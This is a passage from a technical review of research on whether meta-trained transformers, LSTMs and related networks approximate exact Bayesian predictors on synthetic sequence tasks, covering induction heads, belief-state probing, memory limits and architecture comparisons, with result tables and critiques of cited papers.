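No computer can evaluate this sum, because there are infinitely many programs and some run forever without producing more output. Sampling is easy, though, because it only requires running random instructions and recording what the computer prints. Meta-training requires only samples, so in principle it can approximate a Bayesian predictor that can't be computed. Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, stopping each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output.

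The exact predictor's loss could not be computed, so the networks were compared with an upper bound on it. If a program with $\ell$ instructions prints a sequence, the exact predictor's loss on that sequence is at most $\ell \log_2 7$ bits. For ten instructions the bound is 28 bits, whereas guessing uniformly among the 17 possible symbols would give a loss of 1,046 bits over the whole sequence. All the networks had losses below the bound. The exact predictor's loss is also below the bound, however, because other programs print the same output and their weights add to the output's probability. The result therefore shows that the networks learned a great deal about the programs' outputs, but not how close they came to Solomonoff induction. Most of these outputs were also simple, and only about one program in 5,000 produced an irregular pattern.

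### Structure shared across a sequence

A transition row of a Markov chain is the distribution of the next token after a given token. In much of the work on these chains, the rows are independent, so what follows one token gives no evidence about what follows another. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), for example, includes an experiment that draws all of each sequence's rows independently. The best predictor there counts how often each token has followed the current context and adds a small constant to each count. Feder and Urbanke built sources with related rows, so a good predictor has to combine evidence from different parts of the sequence.

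A level from 0 to 8 controlled how predictable the rows were. At level 0 the token probabilities are not specific to the row, and at higher levels each row puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Every training sequence came from a newly drawn source, whereas Raventós and colleagues (2023) used a fixed set of tasks. The table gives the largest gap to the exact Bayesian predictor at any tested context length, in bits per token. Where there were two runs, it gives the worse one.

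| Source | Hidden in each new sequence | Two layers | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, known encoding | Two sets of transition rows | 0.124 | 0.049 (4 layers) |
| Product, hidden encoding | The rows and the encoding | 0.13 | 0.025 (8 layers) |
| Uniform base | 64 rows and their level | 0.087 | 0.041 (4 layers) |
| Shared base | Token preferences, rows and level | 0.220 | 0.007 (8 layers, up to 64 tokens) |
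| Pooled families | The family and everything in it | 0.020 | 0.008 (4 layers, up to 4 tokens) |

Feder and Urbanke point out that all of these sources are synthetic, with at most 64 symbols, and that their largest network has only 26 million weights. They trained some of the two-layer networks only once.

**Product sources.** As in the earlier 16-symbol example, each token stands for a pair of values, and each value follows its own Markov chain. The encoding is the table that matches pairs to tokens. With a fixed encoding of 8 × 8 pairs, the two-layer transformer was within 0.009 bits of the exact predictor after 1,024 tokens. The researchers also compared how many tokens each predictor needed to reduce its regret to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 bits. In six of twelve cases, both reached the target at the same tested length. In the other six, the transformer needed about 20% more tokens, for example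 862 instead of 725.

In the 16-symbol example, the encoding changes with every sequence, so the network has to work out which tokens share a value. The exact predictor sums over all possible encoding tables, but a network of this size can't go through them one by one. The next table gives the regret after 1,024 tokens and the total gap to the exact predictor over the sequence for two training runs.

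| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret (bits) | Total gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian | – | 0.038 | 0 |
| 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.143, 0.134 | 108, 105 |
| 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.128, 0.120 | 100, 99 |
| 4 layers | 6.4 million | 0.109, 0.075 | 94, 56 |
| 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.107, 0.056 | 89, 37 |
| 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.040, 0.040 | 9.6, 8.5 |

A Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs and treats the tokens as an ordinary Markov chain has a regret of 0.124 bits, so the two-layer networks gained little or nothing from the hidden structure. Four times as much training barely helped them. The eight-layer networks used the structure almost fully, but they differed from the smaller ones in training schedule as well as size. The two four-layer runs ended with regrets of 0.107 and 0.056 bits. A four-layer network can evidently represent a better predictor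 than the first run found, so part of that run's regret came from training.

Even the eight-layer networks had a gap of more than 0.02 bits after 256 tokens, about ten times the gap at the end. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the averaging is hardest at this point, because the evidence has ruled out many encodings but still leaves more than one plausible.

In shared-base sources, each sequence has its own set of common and rare tokens, and the next-token probabilities after each context are a modified version of these shared preferences, so a token that is common after one context is likely to be common after others. After 64 tokens, the gap between the networks and the exact predictor was as large as 0.220 bits with two layers and 0.040 with four, but below 0.007 with eight layers and more training. The exact predictor's own regret can be much larger than these gaps. At level 8, it was still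 0.58 bits after 1,024 tokens, and the eight-layer networks were within 0.005 bits of it. All of these tests used the same steepness for the drop from common to rare tokens, although training had varied it.

The uniform-base source is a control. Its contexts share no preferences, so tokens seen in other contexts give almost no information about the next token.

**Pooled families.** In the last experiment, each sequence came from one of three families: product sources with a known encoding, uniform-base sources or shared-base sources. The exact predictor weights each family's forecast by the family's posterior probability. Not knowing the family can add at most $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, to its total loss. Over the first four predictions it added 0.176 bits, compared with 0.209 and 0.212 for the two-layer transformers. Most shared-base and uniform-base sources could have come from either family,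 so some of the uncertainty never goes away, and a network that assigned all its probability to one family in those cases would be wrong.

### Tests that average loss cannot replace

A predictor can have a small average gap and still make large errors on rare sources. Li and Teng (2026) prove in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that if a predictor's total gap to Bayes is $\eta$ bits, its extra squared error on a source with prior weight $w$ can be of order $\eta/w$, although the average over the prior is only of order $\eta$. Their proof uses an opening sequence that is rare in the mixture but certain under one source. Suppose this opening has probability 1/1,000 under the mixture, and a network assigns probability 50% to each of the ten bits that follow it. This adds at most 0.01 bits to the network's average loss, even if the source makes all ten bits perfectly predictable.

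Feder and Urbanke therefore tested their transformers in four situations where the exact predictor behaves distinctively. They worked out that behaviour from the training mixture and the test source, without fitting anything to the transformers' results. A network with a good average loss could have failed any of these tests.

**A mismatched source.** The researchers took product sources with a known encoding and shuffled the 64 token labels. A predictor that still uses the old encoding reads the wrong pair of values from each token, and these values no longer follow independent chains. The exact predictor can only fit two independent chains, so part of its loss remains however long the sequence is. Let $a$ and $b$ be the values it reads from the current token, $a'$ and $b'$ the next ones, and $H$ the entropy. Feder and Urbanke show that the lasting regret is the loss from treating the values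 as independent, minus the loss that even a predictor with the true source built in would have:

$$\bigl[\,H(a' \mid a) + H(b' \mid b)\,\bigr] - H(a', b' \mid a, b)$$

Suppose the two values are fair coin flips that always agree. The next token then has one bit of uncertainty, but a predictor that treats the values as independent has a loss of two bits, so its lasting regret is one bit.

For level-4 sources, the formula gave a limit of 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens, the exact predictor's regret was 2.299 bits and the two-layer transformer's was 2.309. At level 1, the limit was 0.966 bits, the exact predictor's regret was 1.039 and the transformer's was 1.040. The transformer matched the exact predictor less closely earlier in the sequence. After 32 tokens at level 4, the two-layer transformer was 0.21 bits worse than the exact predictor, and a four-layer transformer was 0.06 bits worse.

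The researchers tested a mid-sequence change by replacing the transition rows of one or both values after 256 tokens of a product source. Training had included no such changes for either predictor. The exact predictor handles the two values separately, and KL divergence adds across independent parts, so changing both must add exactly twice as much regret as changing one. For the transformer, one change added 0.173 bits after 1,024 tokens and two added 0.350. Any predictor that treats the two values separately and in the same way would show this doubling. The transformer's regret also followed the exact predictor's curve before and after the change, which is stronger evidence for Bayesian prediction.

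A similar test with coins did reveal differences. The coin landed heads with probability 0.2 for 128 flips and 0.8 from then on. By the change, tails outnumber heads by about 77, and the exact predictor for the two-coin mixture needs roughly another 128 flips to cancel that lead. The transformer trained on this mixture also adapted slowly, but at flip 228 its regret was 0.17 bits lower than the exact predictor's. By that point there are about 106 heads, roughly ten standard deviations from what either training coin would produce, so training had hardly constrained the transformer's forecast. Training on uniformly distributed biases covers every proportion of heads, and the transformer trained that way stayed within 0.009 bits of its exact counterpart.

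When a token appears for the first time, the sequence contains no example of what follows it. With a shared base, the exact predictor can still use the preferences it has inferred from other contexts. At level 1, after 64 tokens, this made its loss 0.799 bits lower than that of a uniform forecast, and an eight-layer transformer's loss was 0.793 bits lower. With a uniform base, the exact forecast for a new token is uniform, and the loss of the transformer trained on that source was less than 0.0005 bits higher than that of the exact forecast.

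Simply predicting the tokens that have been common so far would not explain both results. On the uniform-base source, that strategy did 0.34 bits worse than a uniform forecast. On shared-base sources at level 8, it did 0.21 bits worse than the exact predictor, compared with 0.01 bits for the transformer.

**The onset of copying.** When a token appears again, a predictor can raise the probability of whatever followed it last time. This helps only if the order of the tokens matters. In a shared-base source at level 0, every token is an independent draw from the same distribution, so copying only adds errors. At higher levels, copying improves predictions once the sequence is long enough.

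To measure how much token order improves prediction, the researchers trained a second transformer on the same sequences with the tokens shuffled after the first position. It could learn how common each token is, but not which tokens tend to follow which. They compared its loss on ordered sequences with that of the normally trained transformer, and made the same comparison between the exact predictor and a Bayesian one that uses only frequencies. The table shows how many bits were saved on the next prediction by using token order.

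| Level | Tokens seen | Exact Bayesian | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | −0.064 | −0.085, −0.086 |
| 0 | 32 | −0.031 | −0.067, −0.061 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.062 | 0.055, 0.057 |
| 3 | 32 | 0.183 | 0.184, 0.181 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.262 | 0.263 |

Copying helped the transformers at the same levels where it helped the exact predictor, and by nearly the same amount. At level 0 copying hurt both, but after 32 tokens it hurt the transformers about twice as much. The difference of roughly 0.03 bits is similar to the four-layer networks' usual gap from the exact Bayesian predictor on these sources.

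## How a network can carry out the update inside

On coin flips, a small transformer's total loss stays within thousandths of a bit of the exact Bayesian predictor's, but we can't tell from this how the network computes its forecasts. It may store a sufficient statistic of the context, update it after each token and compute the forecast from it. Ortega and colleagues argued that meta-training causes a network to carry out this procedure in its memory. They trained a 20-cell LSTM on sequences of ten flips and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The plot closely resembled the grid of head and tail counts that the exact predictor has to store.

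### Translating between two memories

A resemblance between two plots is hard to measure. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, turned the comparison into a quantitative test. They used ten prediction tasks, each lasting 20 steps, for which the exact machine is known and small:

| Observations | Stored numbers | Update after observing $x$ | Forecast |
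|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips (heads = 1) | $\alpha, \beta$ | add $x$ to $\alpha$ and $1-x$ to $\beta$ | heads with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ |
| Three categories | $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \alpha_3$ | add 1 to $\alpha_x$ | category $i$ with probability $\alpha_i/\sum_j \alpha_j$ |
| Gaussian values | mean $m$, precision $p$ | $m \leftarrow \frac{pm+\tau x}{p+\tau}$, then $p \leftarrow p+\tau$ | Gaussian, mean $m$, variance $\frac1p+\frac1\tau$ |
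| Exponential values | $\alpha, \beta$ | add 1 to $\alpha$ and $x$ to $\beta$ | Lomax distribution with parameters $\alpha, \beta$ |

The prior sets the starting values of the stored numbers. In the Gaussian case, precision is one divided by the variance, and $\tau$ is the known precision of each observation. If the stored mean is $m = 0$, the stored precision is $p = 1$, and $\tau = 1$, observing a 2 moves the mean to 1 and raises the precision to 2.

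Four other tasks were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten LSTM networks on each of the 14 tasks. They compared the networks with the exact solutions, using the KL divergence between forecasts on the prediction tasks and average reward on the bandits, where several policies can be optimal. The networks were almost indistinguishable from the exact solutions on both measures.

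To compare the internal workings, they borrowed the idea of simulation from theoretical computer science. Suppose each machine has an update rule $g$, which gives the next state, and an output rule $f$. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if some function $\phi$ translates every state $s$ of $N$ into a state of $M$ so that, for every input $x$,

$$\phi\bigl(g_N(x, s)\bigr) = g_M\bigl(x, \phi(s)\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad f_N(x, s) = f_M\bigl(x, \phi(s)\bigr)$$

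The first condition means that updating and then translating gives the same state as translating and then updating. The second means that the outputs agree.

An LSTM's memory is a list of real numbers, so these conditions can hold only approximately. Mikulik and colleagues reduced this memory, which had 64 numbers on the prediction tasks, to as many dimensions as the exact machine's statistic has, between two and four. This kept 88% to 97% of the variance. They then trained a small separate network to act as $\phi$ and tested it on 500 new episodes. State dissimilarity was the squared error of the translated states, and output dissimilarity measured how much the output changed when it was computed from the translated state.

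States translated from the LSTM to the Bayesian machine were accurate, and the Bayesian machine's outputs from them were close to the LSTM's own. When states were translated the other way, the LSTM's outputs were sometimes clearly wrong. Mikulik and colleagues think this happens because the LSTMs store more than they need. For example, the sequences HTH and THH lead to the same Bayesian state but may leave an LSTM in two different states, and no function can translate one state into two. Part of the error may also come from the translation procedure, which filled in the remaining dimensions of the LSTM's memory with their average values.

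Untrained networks complicate these results, because their state dissimilarity was often no higher than that of trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect". An LSTM with random weights tends to reach a different state for each input history, so its state effectively records the whole history, and the translating network can work out the counts from it. A low state dissimilarity shows that the memory contains the statistic, but not that training put it there. The match in outputs is better evidence, since it also depends on how the network uses its memory.

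### Counting with attention

A transformer can instead count by looking back at the earlier tokens. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied this on Markov chains, mostly with two or three symbols. Every sequence came from a new chain, whose transition rows were drawn independently and uniformly from all possible distributions. If symbol $i$ has occurred $N_i$ times before and $j$ followed it $c_{ij}$ times, the forecast for $j$ after $i$ is given by an add-one rule, where $k$ is the number of symbols:

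$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

In the sequence ABACABBA, the last symbol is A, and the three earlier As were followed by B, C and B. Adding one to each symbol's count gives a forecast of 1/6 for A, 3/6 for B and 2/6 for C.

Attention is the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer. Each position takes a weighted average of vectors from itself and earlier positions, and the weights depend on how well its query matches their keys. Edelman and colleagues proved that two layers of attention are enough to collect the counts. In the first layer, every position copies the symbol just before it:

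| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | A | B | A | C | A | B | B | A |
| Copied symbol | – | A | B | A | C | A | B | B |

In the second layer, position 8 attends to the positions whose copied symbol is A, which are 2, 4 and 6, and averages their symbols. This gives 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C. Edelman and colleagues call this circuit a statistical induction head. It averages over what followed every earlier occurrence of the current token, whereas an ordinary induction head looks up what followed one of them.

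The average differs slightly from the add-one forecast because it doesn't reflect the number of matches. Two Bs in three matches should count for less than 200 in 300. Feder and Urbanke note that the network can recover the number of matches from the share of attention on a token that marks the start of the sequence. For example, suppose this start token always gets as much attention as three matches and contributes 1/3 to each symbol. The average is then (1 + 0)/6 for A, (1 + 2)/6 for B and (1 + 1)/6 for C, which equals the add-one forecast. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* describes this kind of smoothing with a start token.

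The trained two-layer transformers came close to the Bayesian loss, and their attention patterns matched the construction. During training, they first gave every symbol the same probability, then predicted from how common each symbol was in the sequence, and after a long plateau switched abruptly to using transition counts. Learning to predict from symbol frequencies seems to delay learning to use transition counts. When Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains for which symbol frequencies were uninformative, the transformers learned to use transition counts much sooner, even when tested on the original chains.

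In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) explain the abrupt switch with a simplified transformer in which one parameter, $\delta$, controls how strongly the first layer attends to the previous symbol, and another, $\beta$, controls how strongly the second layer attends to matches. Near the plateau, the main improvement in loss is proportional to $\beta\delta$, so neither parameter helps much while the other is close to zero. Weak correlations in finite sequences slowly increase both parameters, and the loss falls steeply once both are large enough.

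### Statistics and a forecast map

Feder and Urbanke describe Bayesian prediction in general as two steps, written for the probability of token $b$ after context $x$ as

$$P(b \mid x) = F\bigl(S(x)\bigr)_b$$

Here $S$ collects statistics from the context and $F$ turns them into a forecast. In a transformer, they suggest, attention selects the relevant positions and adds up their contents, while the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, learn $F$. The prior determines $F$. After HHT, the counts are the same for a network trained on the two-coin mixture and one trained on uniformly distributed biases, but the correct probability of heads is 0.68 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

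For chains with independent rows, $S$ is local, since only what followed earlier occurrences of the current token matters. When different parts of the context share something unknown, the statistics must draw on the whole context. In the shared-base sources, for example, every token is evidence about every row. The total counts show which tokens are common, and the concentration of the rows shows how predictable the source is. When the current token is new, it has no local counts, so the forecast depends entirely on these global statistics. The eight-layer transformers must therefore have used them to make near-optimal forecasts when the current token was new.

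A network needs more steps when each token stands for a pair of values under a hidden encoding. Feder and Urbanke suggest that one layer could count what follows each token, and later layers could compare these counts to find tokens that share a value. The network could then forecast the two values separately and multiply the forecasts, which it could not do before those steps. This would explain why hidden encodings called for deeper networks, but Feder and Urbanke present it as a hypothesis and did not look for these steps inside the networks.

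If the sequence comes from one of a fixed list of chains, the statistic can be simpler. For chain $k$ with transition probabilities $T_k$, Bayes' rule in logarithms is

$$\log P(k \mid x) = \log P(k) + \sum_{i} \log T_k(x_i \mid x_{i-1}) + \text{constant}$$

Each neighbouring pair of symbols contributes a term that doesn't depend on the other pairs. A network could therefore turn each pair into a vector of log probabilities, one per chain, and average the vectors. Multiplying the average by the number of pairs gives the sum.

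Gibson and colleagues found a circuit with this general shape in two-layer transformers trained on a limited number of ten-symbol chains. They traced it by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the forecast changed. The first layer encodes each neighbouring pair as a vector, and attention in the second layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence to form what they call a task vector. The final feed-forward layer combines the task vector with the current symbol to produce the forecast. Further analysis suggested that the task vector represents the posterior over chains rather than the pair counts.

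### Reading beliefs from activations

Researchers can also look for a posterior directly in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sequence. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using hidden Markov models, which are sources that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. Every training sequence came from the same hidden Markov model, so the network had to infer the current state, not which source produced the sequence. The two problems are closely related mathematically, because a source's identity can be treated as a hidden state that never changes.

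The probabilities of the hidden states, given the tokens so far, form a belief $\eta$. If $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting token $x$ while moving from one state to another, the belief after $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one. Their first source, Mess3, has three states and the tokens A, B and C, each typical of one state. The belief starts at one third for each state. After an A it is 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%, and after a further B it is 36%, 59% and 5%. Plotted as points in a triangle, the beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal.

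Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 and recorded its residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer adds its output to. They used linear regression to predict the exact belief from the 64 numbers in this vector after the last layer. The predictions reproduced the fractal, even for sequences left out of the regression. The regression failed when the researchers randomly reassigned the beliefs to different sequences, so it could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations. The regression's error also fell as the transformer trained.

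Their second source emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't change the forecast for the second, which is 50% either way, but a predictor needs it to forecast the third. So an optimal network must distinguish some contexts that have the same next-token forecast. The transformer did this, and distances between its representations closely followed distances between the exact beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit). They were much less related to differences in the next-token forecasts ($R^2 = 0.31$). No single layer contained all the beliefs in linear form, so the regression had to use all layers together. Optimal prediction does not require a linear form, since a transformer with hand-set weights solves the same task without one.

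The belief update works one token at a time, whereas attention processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a one-layer transformer handles this on Mess3 sources. They derived the following approximation, in which each token $z_s$ makes a separate correction to the starting belief $\pi$ about the current state $S_d$:

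$$\pi + \sum_{s \le d} \bigl[P(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\bigr]$$

Older tokens carry less information about the current state, so their corrections are smaller. In one trained network, each step further back multiplied the attention weight by about 0.55, as the theory predicts for that source. The theory also predicted the vectors that attention adds up.

Adding separate corrections does not give the same result as applying Bayes' rule. In Shai and colleagues' version of Mess3, the corrections for two As in a row add 52 and 44 percentage points to the first state's initial probability of 33%, giving an impossible 129%, while the exact belief is 97%. Consistent with this, Piotrowski and colleagues found that the fractal after the attention step differed from the fractal of exact beliefs, which appeared only after the feed-forward layer.

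### Whether the network uses what can be decoded

Shai and colleagues point out that they did not directly test whether the network uses the beliefs to carry out Bayesian updating. A regression can find information that the network never uses, or that would be present without any training. Abdullah X (2026) tested both possibilities in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, using two-layer transformers and three versions of a hidden Markov model with four states and six tokens. The versions differed in how clearly the tokens revealed the state. All 15 trained networks came within about 0.02 nats per token of the exact Bayesian loss.

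The table gives the fit of a linear regression from the trained networks' activations to the exact beliefs. The other columns give the regression's error (KL divergence) using trained activations, untrained activations or only the last four tokens.

| How clearly tokens reveal the state | $R^2$, trained | Error, trained | Error, untrained | Error, last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
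| Medium | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.777 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The fits to trained networks were good, but fits to untrained networks were about as good, and fits to the last four tokens were better than either. A high $R^2$ is therefore weak evidence unless researchers also report how well an untrained network does. This does not overturn the Mess3 result, where the error fell during training. X's networks also had much less training, on 1,200 sequences of 40 tokens for at most 30 passes.

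Changing the activations is a more direct test of whether the network uses them. X sorted the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and replaced the activation at one position with a cluster's centre. If the network uses the clusters as states, the forecast should move towards the token probabilities of the chosen state. In the easy version, the divergence from those probabilities fell from 0.785 to 0.323 with the right cluster and rose to 0.938 with a wrong one. The effect was smaller in the medium version, and in the hard version the choice of cluster made no difference. But the replacement changes everything stored in the activation, so it does not isolate the effect of the belief.

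Gibson and colleagues made a more specific change, taking the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserting it while the network read a sequence from another. The network then predicted using the first chain's transition probabilities. The current symbol reached the final layer by a separate route, so the inserted vector supplied only which chain to use. This is good evidence that these networks use the task vector to make their forecasts, but not yet that they perform Bayesian averaging. Evidence for that would require inserting a vector that represents uncertainty between two chains and checking that the forecast is the correctly weighted average of the two chains' predictions.

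## Limits set by memory, architecture and training

A network that cannot represent the exact Bayesian predictor will never match it, however long it trains. Memory is the easiest limit to calculate, because even predicting coin flips requires keeping a count of past outcomes.

### How much memory a coin predictor needs

For coins with a uniformly distributed bias, the exact predictor must distinguish every pair of head and tail counts. To predict 100 flips, it needs 5,050 memory states, one for each pair it could reach before the last flip. For 1,000 flips, it needs 500,500. Storing the current state takes only 13 bits in the first case and 19 in the second, but the requirement keeps growing as the sequence gets longer.

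Predicting the two-coin mixture takes far less memory. A counter that tracks heads minus tails and stops at +10 and −10 has 21 states, and its long-run regret is less than a millionth of a bit per flip. The forecast hardly changes once the counter is near either end, so storing larger differences would improve it very little.

Information theorists model limited memory as a machine with $S$ states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Leighton and Rivest proved that when such a machine estimates a coin's bias, its mean squared error is at least of order $1/S$ for some coins, even with unlimited flips (see the survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023).

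A simple machine achieves this. Imagine a window of $S-1$ flips, $i$ of them heads, in which each new flip replaces an old one chosen at random. The machine stores only $i$. If the new flip is heads, it replaces a tail with probability $1 - i/(S-1)$, and $i$ then rises by one. If it is tails, it replaces a head with probability $i/(S-1)$, and $i$ falls by one. In the long run, $i$ behaves like the number of heads in $S-1$ fresh flips, so the estimate $i/(S-1)$ has a mean squared error of

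$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{S-1}$$

where $\theta$ is the true bias. With 101 states and a fair coin, the typical error is 0.05, however long the sequence. A predictor with a full count is equally accurate after 100 flips and then keeps improving.

The difficulty lies in updating the estimate rather than storing it. One of 101 evenly spaced values is always within 0.005 of the true bias, so storage alone would allow a squared error of order $1/S^2$. But a single flip is weak evidence, and chance runs of heads or tails keep moving the machine away from the best state. With Gaussian measurements, by contrast, a machine can get arbitrarily close to the storage limit by updating only on rare extreme values, which are strong evidence.

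The imaginary window relies on random choices, which a trained network does not normally make. Leighton and Rivest conjectured that deterministic machines must do worse by a factor of $\log S$. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz disproved this in *Deterministic Finite-Memory Bias Estimation* (2022) by constructing a deterministic machine with an error of order $1/S$.

For a predictor with $S$ memory states, the smallest achievable excess log loss per flip is between order $1/S$ and order $(\log S)/S$. The total excess therefore grows in proportion to sequence length, while the exact predictor's regret grows only logarithmically. According to Berg and colleagues, a machine with $S$ states can distinguish two known biases that differ by about $1/S$, but can estimate an unknown bias only to within about $1/\sqrt{S}$.

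These bounds hardly restrict modern networks on short sequences. An LSTM memory of 64 numbers with 32 bits each has up to $2^{2048}$ states. In practice, a network is limited by how many of those states it learns to use reliably. Mikulik and colleagues noted that layers of width 3 should be enough for their prediction tasks, but they used a width of 32 because the smallest networks took longer to train and converged less smoothly.

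They also tested a memory that really is too small by replacing the LSTM with a feed-forward network, which carries nothing over from step to step, and giving it only the last $k$ observations. For a coin with a uniformly distributed bias, the best possible forecast from the last ten flips has a regret of 0.056 bits per flip. This adds up to about 56 bits over 1,000 flips, compared with 4.4 bits for the exact predictor.

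In 20-step episodes, short windows greatly reduced the feed-forward networks' performance. With a window as long as the episode, these networks almost matched the LSTM on some tasks, including one with precise Gaussian observations, but on others their performance levelled off as the window grew. A network that sees the whole episode has all the evidence, so any remaining shortfall comes from how it processes that evidence.

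### Four tasks with known answers

Agarwal and colleagues compared architectures on four tasks with known correct answers. Each task has far too many possible sources for a network to memorize.

- **Bijection learning.** Each sequence hides a new one-to-one matching of 20 inputs to 20 outputs. For a new input, the exact forecast is uniform over the outputs not yet used.
- **Hidden Markov filtering.** Each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. A header describes the model, so the network has to infer the current state but not the source.
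- **Regression.** The network predicts a noisy output from three inputs with unknown weights, after seeing six examples.
- **Associative recall.** The network reads 16 pairs of cues and targets, then has to give the targets for three of the cues.

Their main measure is the average difference between the entropy of the network's forecast and that of the exact one. This is a weaker test than the gap to Bayes, since forecasts of 80% and 20% heads have the same entropy. They therefore also report KL divergences. For transformers, these were 0.00082 nats on new inputs in the bijection task, 0.00011 on hidden Markov filtering and 0.034 on regression, where a feed-forward network of similar size scored 0.22.

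Agarwal and colleagues describe the transformers' inference as exact. For bijections, the forecasts are exact to about two decimal places, but they wrongly state that the entropy error of 0.003 bits is below single-precision rounding noise, which is thousands of times smaller than that error. The divergence for regression is about 300 times that for hidden Markov filtering, so they use "exact" for results that differ widely in accuracy.

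The reported total variation distance and average divergence for hidden Markov filtering are also inconsistent. The distance is 0.018, meaning that 1.8% of the probability is on the wrong outcomes, but by Pinsker's inequality, an average divergence of 0.00011 nats allows a distance of at most 0.0074. A distance of 0.018 requires a divergence of at least 0.00065 nats, about six times the reported value. The bijection figures conflict in the same way, though by less.

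**Longer sequences.** Agarwal and colleagues trained the hidden Markov networks on 20-step sequences and tested them on sequences 1.5 and 2.5 times as long. The table gives the entropy error in bits, averaged over all steps.

| Network | 20 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.0288 |
| Transformer without attention in its top two layers | 0.0016 | 0.555 | 1.79 |
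| Feed-forward | 0.409 | – | 0.402 |

They take the transformer's gradual loss of accuracy as strong evidence that it learned a general update rule. But the 30-step average includes the first 20 steps. If the transformer is as accurate on those steps as before, its error on the last ten averages about 0.037 bits, or 500 times the error within the training length. The forecasts are still useful, but they are much less accurate than the ones used to support the claim of exactness.

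The second row shows that a low error at the training length does not imply a low error on longer sequences. Without attention in its top layers, the transformer had an error below 0.002 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 bits at 50 steps. For comparison, the maximum entropy for five outcomes is 2.32 bits. Other designs have also extended well to longer sequences in some cases. For example, the LSTMs of Mikulik and colleagues were trained on 20 steps and still predicted well at 30.

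**Architectures.** Agarwal and colleagues trained and compared transformers, LSTMs, feed-forward networks and Mamba, a recurrent design in which each input controls how the memory changes. In the table below, the first two columns give entropy errors in bits, and the third gives accuracy.

| Architecture | Bijection | Hidden Markov | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
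| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of three operations: accumulating evidence, carrying a belief forward as a hidden state changes, and looking up a stored item by its content. In their account, transformers can do all three, Mamba does the first two well but is weak at the third, and LSTMs can only accumulate evidence. Recall is easy for a transformer because it can attend directly to the matching cue. A recurrent network has to store every pair in advance, because any of them might be needed later.

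The results do not show that LSTMs cannot perform the other two operations. Storing 16 pairs takes about 210 bits, far less than 128 memory cells can hold in principle. The LSTMs of Genewein, Delétang and colleagues matched the exact predictor on coins that changed bias without warning, a task that also requires carrying a belief forward through changes.

Training also has a large effect on error. The transformer in this comparison had an error of 0.049 bits on hidden Markov filtering, about 650 times that of the transformer in the length test, although both have about 2.7 million weights. If tuning can make that much difference within one architecture, an LSTM's error under a single training setup is weak evidence about what LSTMs can represent. Agarwal and colleagues accept that they measured what each architecture achieved under standard training, not the best it could achieve.

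Mamba's good result on hidden Markov filtering has some support from theory. Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, studied a simplified version whose memory follows

$$h_t = A_t\,h_{t-1} + B_t\,x_t$$

where the matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the input. The Kalman filter, which is the exact method for tracking a hidden state that moves linearly with Gaussian noise, has the same form. With the right matrices, the memory therefore holds the exact estimate for a known source. Zhang and Xing also give a theorem for unknown sources, in which the trained network approaches the exact Bayesian predictor as the context grows. However, the theorem assumes that the network is expressive enough and that training finds the global optimum. In their experiments they compared the design only with linear transformers, which are simpler than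 the standard kind.

### When many sources remain plausible

A transformer does nearly the same amount of computation for every token, but the exact forecast is harder to compute at some tokens than at others. It is harder when thousands of sources remain plausible, because the forecast has to average over all of them, than when the context has narrowed them to one and only that source's forecast matters.

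In *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025) tested whether this causes errors. They built 12,288 hidden Markov models, each with 20 hidden states and 50 symbols, from a shared set of parts. Because the number of models is finite, they could compute the exact forecast by running every model on the context and weighting the results. They trained transformers with 1.1 to 25 million parameters on sequences of 200 tokens.

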